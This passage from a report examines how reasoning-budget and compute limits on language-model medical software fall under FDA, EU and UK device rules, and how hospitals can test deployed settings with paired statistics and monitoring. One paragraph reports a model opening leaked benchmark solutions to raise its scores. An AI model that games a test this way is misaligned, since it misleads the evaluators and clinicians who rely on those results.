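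The FDA lists three types of change that may be suitable. The first is better performance from retraining on new data. The second is changes to inputs and compatibility, including different hardware and "updated cloud infrastructure". The third is certain changes in use, such as a version retrained for a subgroup of patients. The list isn't exhaustive, so reasoning budgets aren't excluded just because they don't appear on it.

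The modification protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The supplier sets acceptance criteria in advance and keeps its test data separate from its development data. If a modified device fails the criteria and the supplier cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the change.

FDA also wants the supplier to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. This prevents a series of small losses from adding up. If each update were compared only with the version before it and could be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive, four updates could lower sensitivity by 8 points without failing a test. Applying the same margin to the comparison with the original limits the total loss to 2 points.

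The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. This matters for compute limits because changes that save compute can interact. A shorter reasoning budget and 4-bit weights might each lower accuracy by 1 point alone but by 4 points together, for example if the less precise model needs more steps to correct its mistakes.

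The plan has its own title and version number, which FDA cites in its authorization letter, and a device should have only one authorized plan at a time. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. In the guidance, FDA also asks how users will see the device's version when they review its output. The device's version number would help a hospital notice a new reasoning budget only if the supplier changes the number when it changes the budget.

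FDA recommends that the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, state that the device has an authorized plan. After a change, the supplier should update the labelling to describe the change, the device's current performance and the supporting evidence. FDA advises against describing planned changes as part of the current device, because this could mislead users. If a supplier departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order.

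### A halved reasoning budget

Suppose a supplier has a 510(k) for software that uses a language model to read hospital records and alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The version FDA reviewed had a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens, which take 50 seconds at 40 tokens per second. A hospital wants alerts within 30 seconds, so the supplier cuts the budget to 1,000 tokens, which take 25 seconds. The weights, the prompt and the intended use stay the same.

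A change to the reasoning budget needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The budget can reasonably be considered part of the software's design because it helps determine which patients trigger an alert. If halving it lowers sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the software misses 50 more patients out of every 1,000 with sepsis, and a supplier would find it hard to argue that this effect is insignificant.

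If accuracy stays the same and alerts arrive sooner, the supplier could reasonably decide that it does not need a new submission. It would then record the decision and the evidence for it in its quality system. But the accuracy test has to be large enough to detect a serious loss of accuracy. If the software detects 90 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%, so a test of that size could easily miss a drop of several percentage points.

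FDA could probably authorize the change in advance. The closest example in its guidance is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. The supplier's plan for changes allows faster detection as long as sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the device correctly clears) do not fall below a set level. The supplier makes image processing 20% faster, finds that accuracy is equivalent and releases the new version without another submission.

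That supplier retrained its model, whereas the sepsis supplier only changes a setting. The difference should not matter much, because the law covers changes to devices generally. FDA's patient-monitor example also suggests that a plan may trade a small loss in one measure for a gain in another. The example permits changes that reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. FDA's reviewers would have to decide whether faster alerts justify a similar margin.

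A plan for the halved budget might contain the following entries. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Reduce the budget from 2,000 tokens to no fewer than 1,000, by manual update, at all sites |
| Protocol: data management | Records from several hospitals, kept separate from development |
| Protocol: retraining | None, because the weights do not change |
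| Protocol: performance evaluation | Sensitivity and specificity within 2 points of the original device; 95% of alerts within 30 seconds |
| Protocol: update procedures | Tell users the new budget and measured performance; keep a way to restore the old budget |
| Impact assessment | Weigh earlier alerts against missed cases; test the new budget together with any other planned change |

The supplier must have this entry in its authorized plan before it makes the change. A plan that covers only retraining doesn't authorize a new compute budget, so the supplier would have to apply the ordinary test of whether the change is significant.

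A supplier that judges the change insignificant can make it without telling FDA first, and the hospital may not see the supplier's internal record. This is legal if the judgment is sound. A supplier might also treat the compute budget as a technical setting and never assess the change, which would be a failure of its quality system. An inspector could find that failure later, but probably only by looking for it.

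Some systems automatically lower the compute budget when the server is busy. FDA's guidance uses "continuous learning" for changes software makes to the AI model, and a fixed rule that responds to server load involves no learning. If the rule was part of the device FDA reviewed, each switch is arguably normal operation and not a new modification. The evidence for authorization should then cover the smallest budget the rule allows, since the device will use it for some patients.

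### Decision support that is not a device

All of this applies only to software that is legally a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some clinical decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one issued on January 6. To fall outside device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

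1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

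Software that uses a patient's record and approved drug information to list asthma treatment options can qualify, but software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers cannot. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

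The urgency of the decision matters mainly under the fourth criterion. FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasons for a recommendation. FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and so is the software in the halved-budget case.

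Lawyers interpreted FDA's January changes differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argued that FDA had retreated from treating time pressure as a factor, and so expanded the range of software that escapes regulation. The National Law Review pointed out that one passage still applied time pressure to the third criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) found that FDA was still concerned about time-critical recommendations. FDA's January 29 version deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third criterion, but several of its examples still cite both the third and fourth criteria. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so failing the fourth is enough to make it one.

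The guidance uses pairs of examples to show which software FDA intends to regulate. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate similar software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a care pathway can also avoid enforcement if it is for chronic back pain, but not if it is for back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

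FDA looks at the urgency of the clinical decision, so a short response-time limit does not by itself make software a device. If a doctor wants an answer about long-term cholesterol treatment within 10 seconds simply to avoid waiting, the software could still be exempt. Its supplier could then halve the reasoning budget without submitting anything to FDA. Regulators review the most urgent uses but may leave much everyday question answering unreviewed.

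Compute limits could still affect whether software qualifies for the exemption. For software to meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the supplier tell clinicians how it validated the software and whether any expected patient data were missing. Validation results do not describe the product accurately if they were obtained with a larger reasoning budget than the product uses. A token cap could also cut off the part of an answer that lists missing data or gives reasons. FDA does not discuss these situations, but a supplier that ignored them would have a weaker claim that clinicians can check the software's recommendations.

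The status of general medical chatbots is less clear. Frier Levitt, a law firm, notes that the 2026 guidance does not directly address chatbots or documentation assistants. The same chatbot may answer both routine and urgent drug questions. FDA looks at intended use, so a chatbot's status depends largely on what the supplier designs and markets it to do.

### Speed and hardware as part of the evidence

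Suppliers of radiological triage software already use speed as part of their evidence of effectiveness. This software analyzes scans and notifies clinicians about images that may need urgent review. Under 21 CFR 892.2080, the supplier must show that its product provides effective triage, and the regulation gives "improved time to review of prioritized images" as an example. The labelling must summarize both triage effectiveness and diagnostic accuracy.

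The regulation doesn't set a limit in seconds. The time saved depends on the hospital's usual queue as well as on the software:

time saved = usual wait for review − (processing and notification time + time for the clinician to respond)

If a scan usually waits 30 minutes, the software takes 3 minutes and the clinician responds in 5, the software saves 22 minutes. If a slower server raises the processing time to 8 minutes, the software saves only 17, with no change in accuracy. If the supplier instead shortens the analysis to save time, accuracy may fall. Suppliers have to report both measures, so a new study of the faster configuration would show the time saved and any loss of accuracy.

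This rule would be a useful model for language-model alerts, but it does not by itself require a supplier to retest after every change in processing time. FDA's example plan for software that prioritizes X-rays with misplaced feeding tubes includes changes to increase sensitivity and to make the software compatible with more X-ray machines. The short example gives no target for processing time, although a complete plan could include one.

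In January 2025, FDA also issued broader draft guidance on managing AI devices from design through use. *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*, a guide from the software vendor Greenlight Guru, still described it as a draft in May 2025. In the draft, FDA asks suppliers to describe the device, including the elements that users can configure, which would cover a reasoning-effort switch. However, FDA does not intend drafts to be implemented, so this one would not give a hospital a firm basis for demanding the information.

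### European and British rules

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to tell the organizations that use it what accuracy they tested and what accuracy users can expect. Suppliers must also state the computational and hardware resources the system needs and describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. A hospital could reasonably argue that a lower token cap is one of those circumstances.

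Under Annex IV, the technical documentation that suppliers keep for regulators must describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run and the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate it. In principle, an assessor could use this to find a compute gap. But a supplier might report only total processor hours, which would not show how many tokens the model used per patient. Hospitals also have no general right to see the documentation, so they would depend on the instructions that Article 13 requires.

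Under the Act's own test, a change is a substantial modification if the supplier did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Accuracy is one of those requirements, so an unplanned halving of the reasoning budget could require a new assessment if accuracy fell below the required level. Changes that the supplier documented in advance are treated more favourably, as they are under a US plan.

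These duties do not yet apply to AI that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they apply to such products from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2, 2028. For now, hospitals have to rely mainly on the Medical Device Regulation.

That regulation puts most diagnostic and treatment software in a class that needs review by a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices before sale. Suppliers must specify the minimum hardware and network characteristics the software needs. They must also tell the notified body about any substantial changes they plan to make to their quality system or range of devices. For certain higher-risk devices, the notified body must approve changes that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use. Devices still on sale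 under older EU rules can lose their transitional status after a significant change in design or intended purpose.

As in the United States, these tests depend on the effect of a change and could cover a change to a reasoning budget. A minimum hardware requirement is less helpful, because a server that meets it can still be too slow at busy times.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has largely treated model updates as adaptation. Its 2022 program for software and AI distinguishes locked models from those that suppliers retrain in batches and those that learn continuously. In 2023, it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for predetermined change control plans, which call for bounded changes, evidence and transparency. The three regulators also issued principles for good machine learning practice, which, as Paulsen lists them, include testing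 under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring models after deployment. Testing with unlimited reasoning fits poorly with the principle on clinically relevant conditions if the clinic allows the model only 10 seconds, but the principles are not binding and do not mention reasoning budgets.

### When another company runs the model

Existing change control rules arguably already cover compute settings. The legal tests depend on the effects of a change, so a supplier cannot avoid them by calling a lower budget an infrastructure decision. FDA's list of possible plan changes includes hardware and cloud infrastructure. A separate rule for tokens might also become outdated if developers replace today's effort settings with other ways of controlling computation.

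Quality rules also affect the companies that sell components to device suppliers. Since February 2, 2026, FDA's regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device quality systems. Where applicable, the standard calls for vendors to agree in writing to notify the buyer before making changes that affect whether their product meets the buyer's requirements. A device supplier that uses another company's model could specify the version, reasoning effort and response time as requirements in its contract.

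One objection is that these rules only work if the device supplier knows about the change. A company that serves one model to millions of customers may not know that a small drop in reasoning matters to a sepsis alert, and it may refuse to negotiate special terms with a small medical supplier. Setting the reasoning effort in every request protects the device supplier against a new default, but not against a routing error or a recalibrated effort level.

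EU law only partly closes this gap. Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to give documentation to companies that build on their models. The documentation must state the maximum size of inputs and outputs, but it need not state the default reasoning effort. The AI Act will also require suppliers of high-risk systems and their component vendors to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs. The agreement could cover compute settings, though the Act does not list them.

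The law seems to cover the halved budget better than it covers detecting it. Performance monitoring would help with detection. When FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, a conventional AI tool that estimates sepsis risk, it required a plan for managing performance after sale. Paulsen adds that FDA may require monitoring for devices based on generative AI, which includes language models. If the supplier in the sepsis example ran the same test cases every week and recorded the tokens used, it could notice a shorter budget before enough missed patients accumulated to reveal it. A clinician who consults a general chatbot that is not a medical device has no such supplier to run these tests, and device law does not require anyone to assess the change.

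## How to test a system under its real limits

Even where no law requires it, a hospital can measure how a compute limit affects its own system by running the same cases in the published configuration and in the one its staff use, then comparing the answers case by case. Researchers have tried most of the methods below on exam questions, simulated patients built from stored hospital records, and non-medical tasks, but not in live care.

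### Recording the configuration

The hospital needs a record of the deployed system's full configuration, including what the software does when a reply fails. Settings pages can be out of date, so saving complete requests and responses is safer.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 28 configurations on 1,273 MedQA questions in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. For each request, they recorded the model names requested and returned, the provider, the token use, the charge, the times and the reason the reply ended. They also fixed the provider and turned off automatic fallbacks so that every answer came from the intended service. A hospital should do the same when it tests the published configuration, but it should leave the fallbacks on when it tests the deployed one, because clinicians will sometimes get answers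 from them.

### Comparing the same cases

The hospital has to run the system with the published settings on its own cases, after clinicians have agreed on the right answers. It can't use the published score for the comparison, because that score comes from different cases.

The model must not be able to look those answers up. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* used one programming benchmark whose project files still contained the official solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. Its success rate was 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at extra-high, but both fell to 59.1% after the researchers removed the solutions and restricted internet access. These rates are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but much of the apparent benefit of higher effort may have come from copying. A medical model with web search could likewise copy answers from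 published case reports.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 cases at both settings and gets these results.

| | Deployed setting right | Deployed setting wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tested setting right | 770 | 80 |
| Tested setting wrong | 50 | 100 |

The tested setting is right on 850 cases and the deployed one on 820, so the gap is 3 percentage points. The 870 cases on which both are right or both are wrong do not affect the gap. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 130. If the settings were equally accurate, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √130, or about 11.4. The statistic is

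z = (80 − 50) / √(80 + 50) = 30 / 11.4 ≈ 2.6

Chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.8 to 5.2 points. An analyst might ignore the pairing and compare 85% with 82% as if they came from separate groups of patients. That test would give a statistic of about 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the analyst might conclude that the limit does no harm.

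Although 130 results changed, the average difference was only 3 points because gains and losses partly cancelled. Freyer and colleagues found the same number of changed results between Jev, the option-picking model mentioned earlier, and the similar Luna Decisions, whose scores were 0.79 points apart. Jev alone was right on 60 questions, and Luna Decisions alone was right on 70. The statistic for this pair is 0.9, so neither model is clearly better, but swapping one for the other would still change many answers.

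To measure how many answers change by chance, the hospital should run each setting at least twice. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options changed commercial models' answers about as often as asking the same question again in the same order. Without the repeat runs, the reordering would have seemed to cause changes that were mostly random. In the example, if two runs at the tested setting differ on 90 cases and the two settings differ on 130, most of the changed answers are also random, but the net loss of 30 would still be hard to explain by chance.

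Differences between effort levels can be too small for a test of this size to detect. Freyer and colleagues ran three models at a low and a higher effort level, changing nothing else. Higher effort changed accuracy by +1.0 points for GPT-6 Luna, −0.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and +1.3 for Qwen3.8-27B, but no change was significant. Paired counts also work for other parts of the configuration. For example, *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the queries that a document search handled correctly before an upgrade but not afterwards.

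### Rare serious errors

A test of 1,000 cases is far too small to rule out rare errors. If the system makes no dangerous errors in 1,000 cases at its deployed setting, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit).

Suppose the limit doubles the rate of dangerous errors from 1 to 2 per 1,000 cases. The hospital would need about 8,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the increase if the deployed setting repeats every dangerous error of the tested setting and adds an equal number of new ones. It would need about 23,000 if the two settings fail on different patients.

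Few hospitals could grade that many answers. A hospital can instead collect cases in which a mistake would be dangerous, such as those where a drug interacts with the patient's existing treatment, and test both settings on several hundred of them. This shows how often each setting fails on such cases, but the hospital would still have to estimate from its records how often the cases occur.

### Late replies and other budgets

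The hospital should score a late or blank reply by what its clinicians would have received. It should be especially careful with retries, which can raise scores. Freyer and colleagues allowed up to ten retries after a failed reply, with a time limit of 10 minutes per attempt. GLM-5, a downloadable model, scored 94.97% with these retries but 89.71% on first attempts. If the hospital has a spending cap, it should also count any run that exceeds the cap as a failure. The programming benchmark in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* does this for any run that costs more than $5, even if the solution works.

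Testing a model at only two compute budgets can give a misleading picture of how compute affects its accuracy. In *CaveBench*, a Gemini model scored 15.5% at low effort, 21.5% at medium and 8.0% at high, so a test of only low and high would have missed the improvement at medium. A hospital should therefore also test at least one setting below and one above the one it plans to use. Those results will also be useful if it later changes the setting.

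The range should include reasoning turned off, but that setting isn't always the cheapest for systems that use tools. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much as low effort because each call processed the growing history again.

### Difficulty and urgency

Results by type of case show where extra reasoning helps. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on four sets of medical questions, both with reasoning off and with reasoning at medium effort.

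| Questions | Number | Reasoning off (%) | Medium effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, some unanswerable | 1,373 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Research questions with the abstract | 500 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Difficult published cases | 915 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 34 | 76.5 | 82.4 |

Medium effort produced 67 more correct answers for an extra $2.93, or a little over 4 cents each. The journal cases seem to benefit most, but their 5.9-point gain amounts to only two more correct answers.

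Urgent cases raise the same problem of small numbers. In the 1,000-case example, suppose that 100 cases are urgent and that, among these, the tested setting alone is right on 9 and the deployed one alone on 4. That is a loss of 5 points, but the statistic is only 1.4. The hospital should include more urgent cases than it would normally see and then weight the results to match its usual mix:

overall gap = share urgent × urgent gap + share routine × routine gap

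If the gap is 8 points on 500 urgent cases and 2 points on 500 routine ones, and a tenth of the hospital's patients are urgent, the overall gap is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.6 points. Clinicians should label the cases before anyone sees the answers, so that they aren't tempted to call a case difficult because the model got it wrong.

### Using more reasoning only where needed

If extra reasoning helps on only some cases, a hospital can save money by reserving it for those cases. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tested eight models on mathematics, science, command-line and programming tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

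Raising a model's effort setting can even lose more successes than it gains. GPT-5.6 Sol was run once on each of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and once at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved 5 tasks it had failed at high effort and failed 8 it had solved. In another set of runs, with four attempts per task, the rate of such losses was comparable to chance. But a clinician usually gets only one run and cannot assume that the higher setting will succeed wherever the lower one did.

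The researchers propose starting at the lowest effort and rerunning at the highest only when a check finds the answer wrong. This matched or beat always using the highest effort for every model on every benchmark. The median saving was 25% on mathematics, 42% on science and 16% on programming with the solutions removed. On command-line tasks, four of the eight models cost more this way.

Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. On another set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had up to two attempts per task. It solved 59.6% with both at low effort, 76.8% with the first at low and the second at extra-high, and 79.9% with both at extra-high. The average costs per task were $1.69, $3.80 and $6.04, respectively. Starting at low effort therefore mainly saves money.

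Asking the model to choose its own effort level from the task description did not consistently beat a random choice. Users are in no better position to choose, because they see the answer but not how much reasoning went into it or whether less would have been enough. The researchers call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose value buyers cannot judge even after using it.

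### What could replace the correctness check

Most diagnoses can't be checked within seconds, the way a programmer can test code, and results from a biopsy or follow-up visit come too late to help decide whether the model should think for longer. Software can check parts of an answer, such as a dose against a calculator or a prescription against a list of interactions. A clinician can check the rest, but saves little time if they have to review every low-effort answer.

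A model's stated confidence is a poor way to catch its errors. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked GPT-6 Sol at medium effort for the probability of each option, it made 237 errors on the exam questions and gave its wrong choice a probability of at least 90% in 180 of them. Models also often fail to defer when they should. According to Scale AI's *clinicare bench*, sixteen systems gave firm verdicts on 21% to 55% of the cases where the record called for deferral.

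Agreement among several samples is more promising. In the figures from Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula used earlier for routing, all five samples agreed in 15.3% of cases where the majority answer was right and in 0.7% where it was wrong. It is easy to misread this as a 0.7% risk of error whenever all five agree. The 0.7% is the share of wrong answers that had full agreement, whereas a clinician needs the share of fully agreed answers that are wrong. That depends on p, the share of all majority answers that are right:

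risk of error = 0.007 × (1 − p) / [0.007 × (1 − p) + 0.153 × p]

| Majority answers that are right | Cases with full agreement | Fully agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 5.1% | 9.6% |

An answer with the same agreement is thus about 19 times as likely to be wrong on the hardest cases in the table as on the easiest. These figures assume that 15.3% and 0.7% hold at every level of difficulty, which is unlikely.

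Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested agreement between repeated runs on a task closer to clinical work. They ran downloadable models on their own servers, and each model questioned a simulated patient, ordered test results and gave a diagnosis. The main set had 551 emergency cases from stored hospital records, covering seven conditions. Software ran each case five times and scored how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The model's diagnosis stood if the score was at least 0.90, and otherwise the case went to a clinician.

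The model kept 272 cases and got 3 wrong, an accuracy of 98.9%. The 279 cases it passed on contained the other 49 errors, but also 230 correct diagnoses that clinicians would have had to review. With only 3 errors, the true error rate among the kept cases could be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.2%.

Agreement also fell when the model had less information. In one experiment, the researchers removed the simulated patient's history, so the patient made up its answers. Accuracy dropped from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement dropped sharply. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words fell much less, and for pneumonia they rose.

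The method worked less well on 990 varied cases from published reports, with a different model. The best accuracy on the cases the model kept was 89.9%, and it kept only 32% of all cases. Some errors remained because the model made the same mistake in every sample, so taking more samples could not reveal them. For example, it repeatedly diagnosed a thyroid disorder in a patient who was secretly taking a drug.

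The right threshold also depends on the configuration. At a threshold of 0.90, the model kept 7 wrong diagnoses with three runs per case, 3 with five runs and 1 with ten. Temperature and the software that compared the diagnoses mattered too. A hospital that lowers the reasoning budget should therefore set the threshold again.

Five runs also use about five times as many tokens as one, which can cancel the saving. In the earlier example of GPT-6 Astra with a 5,000-token record, a request costs 9 cents with short reasoning and 36.5 cents with long reasoning. Five short runs cost 45 cents, more than one long run on every case. If the server reads the record once for all five, they cost 25 cents. The scheme then saves money only if fewer than about 31% of cases go on to long reasoning:

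25 + 36.5 × share escalated < 36.5

Agreement can still be useful, since the hospital may want it for safety even if it costs more. But the benefit should justify the extra compute. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports only modest gains from medical agents that used more than 10 times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

### Monitoring after launch

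Rerunning fixed cases weekly, as suggested for the sepsis supplier, would also help a hospital detect later changes. No trial has shown that this protects patients, but it would address known problems, such as changed defaults and requests sent to the wrong servers. Freyer and colleagues also warn that providers may update a model between runs without reporting it.

Problems will often show up in token use before they show up in accuracy. With 200 cases, a 3-point drop in accuracy is 6 cases, which chance can easily produce. If reasoning averages 2,000 tokens per case with a standard deviation of 1,500, the weekly average has a standard error of about 106 tokens, so a halved budget would stand out at once. The hospital should set its alarm threshold fairly high, because a weekly test at the usual 5% level would give two or three false alarms a year.

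Logs from daily use should record tokens, response times, time-outs, truncated or blank replies, and the model name that the service returns. Comparing these logs with the fixed cases helps to find the cause of a change.

| Change | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reasoning tokens on both fixed and live cases | A new default, version or token cap | The settings in the saved requests |
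| Fewer reasoning tokens on live cases only | Different patients, questions or records | The recent mix of requests |
| More time-outs with the same token use | A busy server or slow network | Queueing and connection times |
| More truncated replies on live cases only | Longer records or harder questions | The token cap on recent cases |

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also recommend logging how often further reasoning changes an answer. A sudden rise in that rate would be a reason to review some of the cases, even though nobody knows at the time which answer is right.

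The hospital also has to test its fallback. Staff can disconnect the model in a training system and check that the screen shows a failure message instead of staying blank. If a smaller model takes over, the hospital should run the fixed cases through it as well. It should also log how often patients' requests reach the smaller model, because a fallback that handles 1% of requests in a normal week might handle most of them on the busiest morning of the year.

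### Is the testing worth it?

One objection is the expense. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, running 1,000 short-record cases twice with short reasoning and twice with long reasoning would cost about $910. Grading would cost more, because if a physician takes 5 minutes per free-text answer, grading just two runs of the 1,000 cases would take 167 hours.

The hospital can reduce this work by not grading pairs of equivalent answers, which do not affect the gap. If the answers differ in substance on 250 cases, a physician grades only 500 answers, which takes 42 hours. Software could identify the equivalent pairs, but it makes mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an automated judge agreed with physicians on 92.3% of 181 diagnoses, and errors at that rate could hide or exaggerate a 3-point gap. A physician should therefore check a sample of the pairs that the software calls equivalent.

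Systems that take many steps are more expensive to test. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* cost about $14,000, although that covered eight models and a detailed analysis of their behaviour. A small hospital that cannot afford a full test could share cases and grading with other hospitals that use the same product, then run a smaller check with its own records and time limit.

Suppliers may also hide the settings. A hospital can still send test cases through the product, time the replies and grade them, which measures what its clinicians receive. But it cannot tell whether a poor result comes from low effort, a small model or a bad search. It can also ask the supplier for advance notice of changes, and retest if response time or answer length changes without explanation.

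The hardest objection to answer is that results go out of date with each model release. Higher effort raised accuracy in two of the models Freyer and colleagues tested and lowered it in the third, so a gap measured on one model is a weak guide to the gap on its successor. However, the cases, answer key and testing software can be reused. If each reply takes 50 seconds and the system can handle ten at a time, 1,000 cases take less than an hour and a half. Grading takes longer, so a hospital should try to keep the old version running until grading is finished. Some suppliers do not allow this, and the new model may then be used in patient care before anyone has tested it at the clinic's settings.
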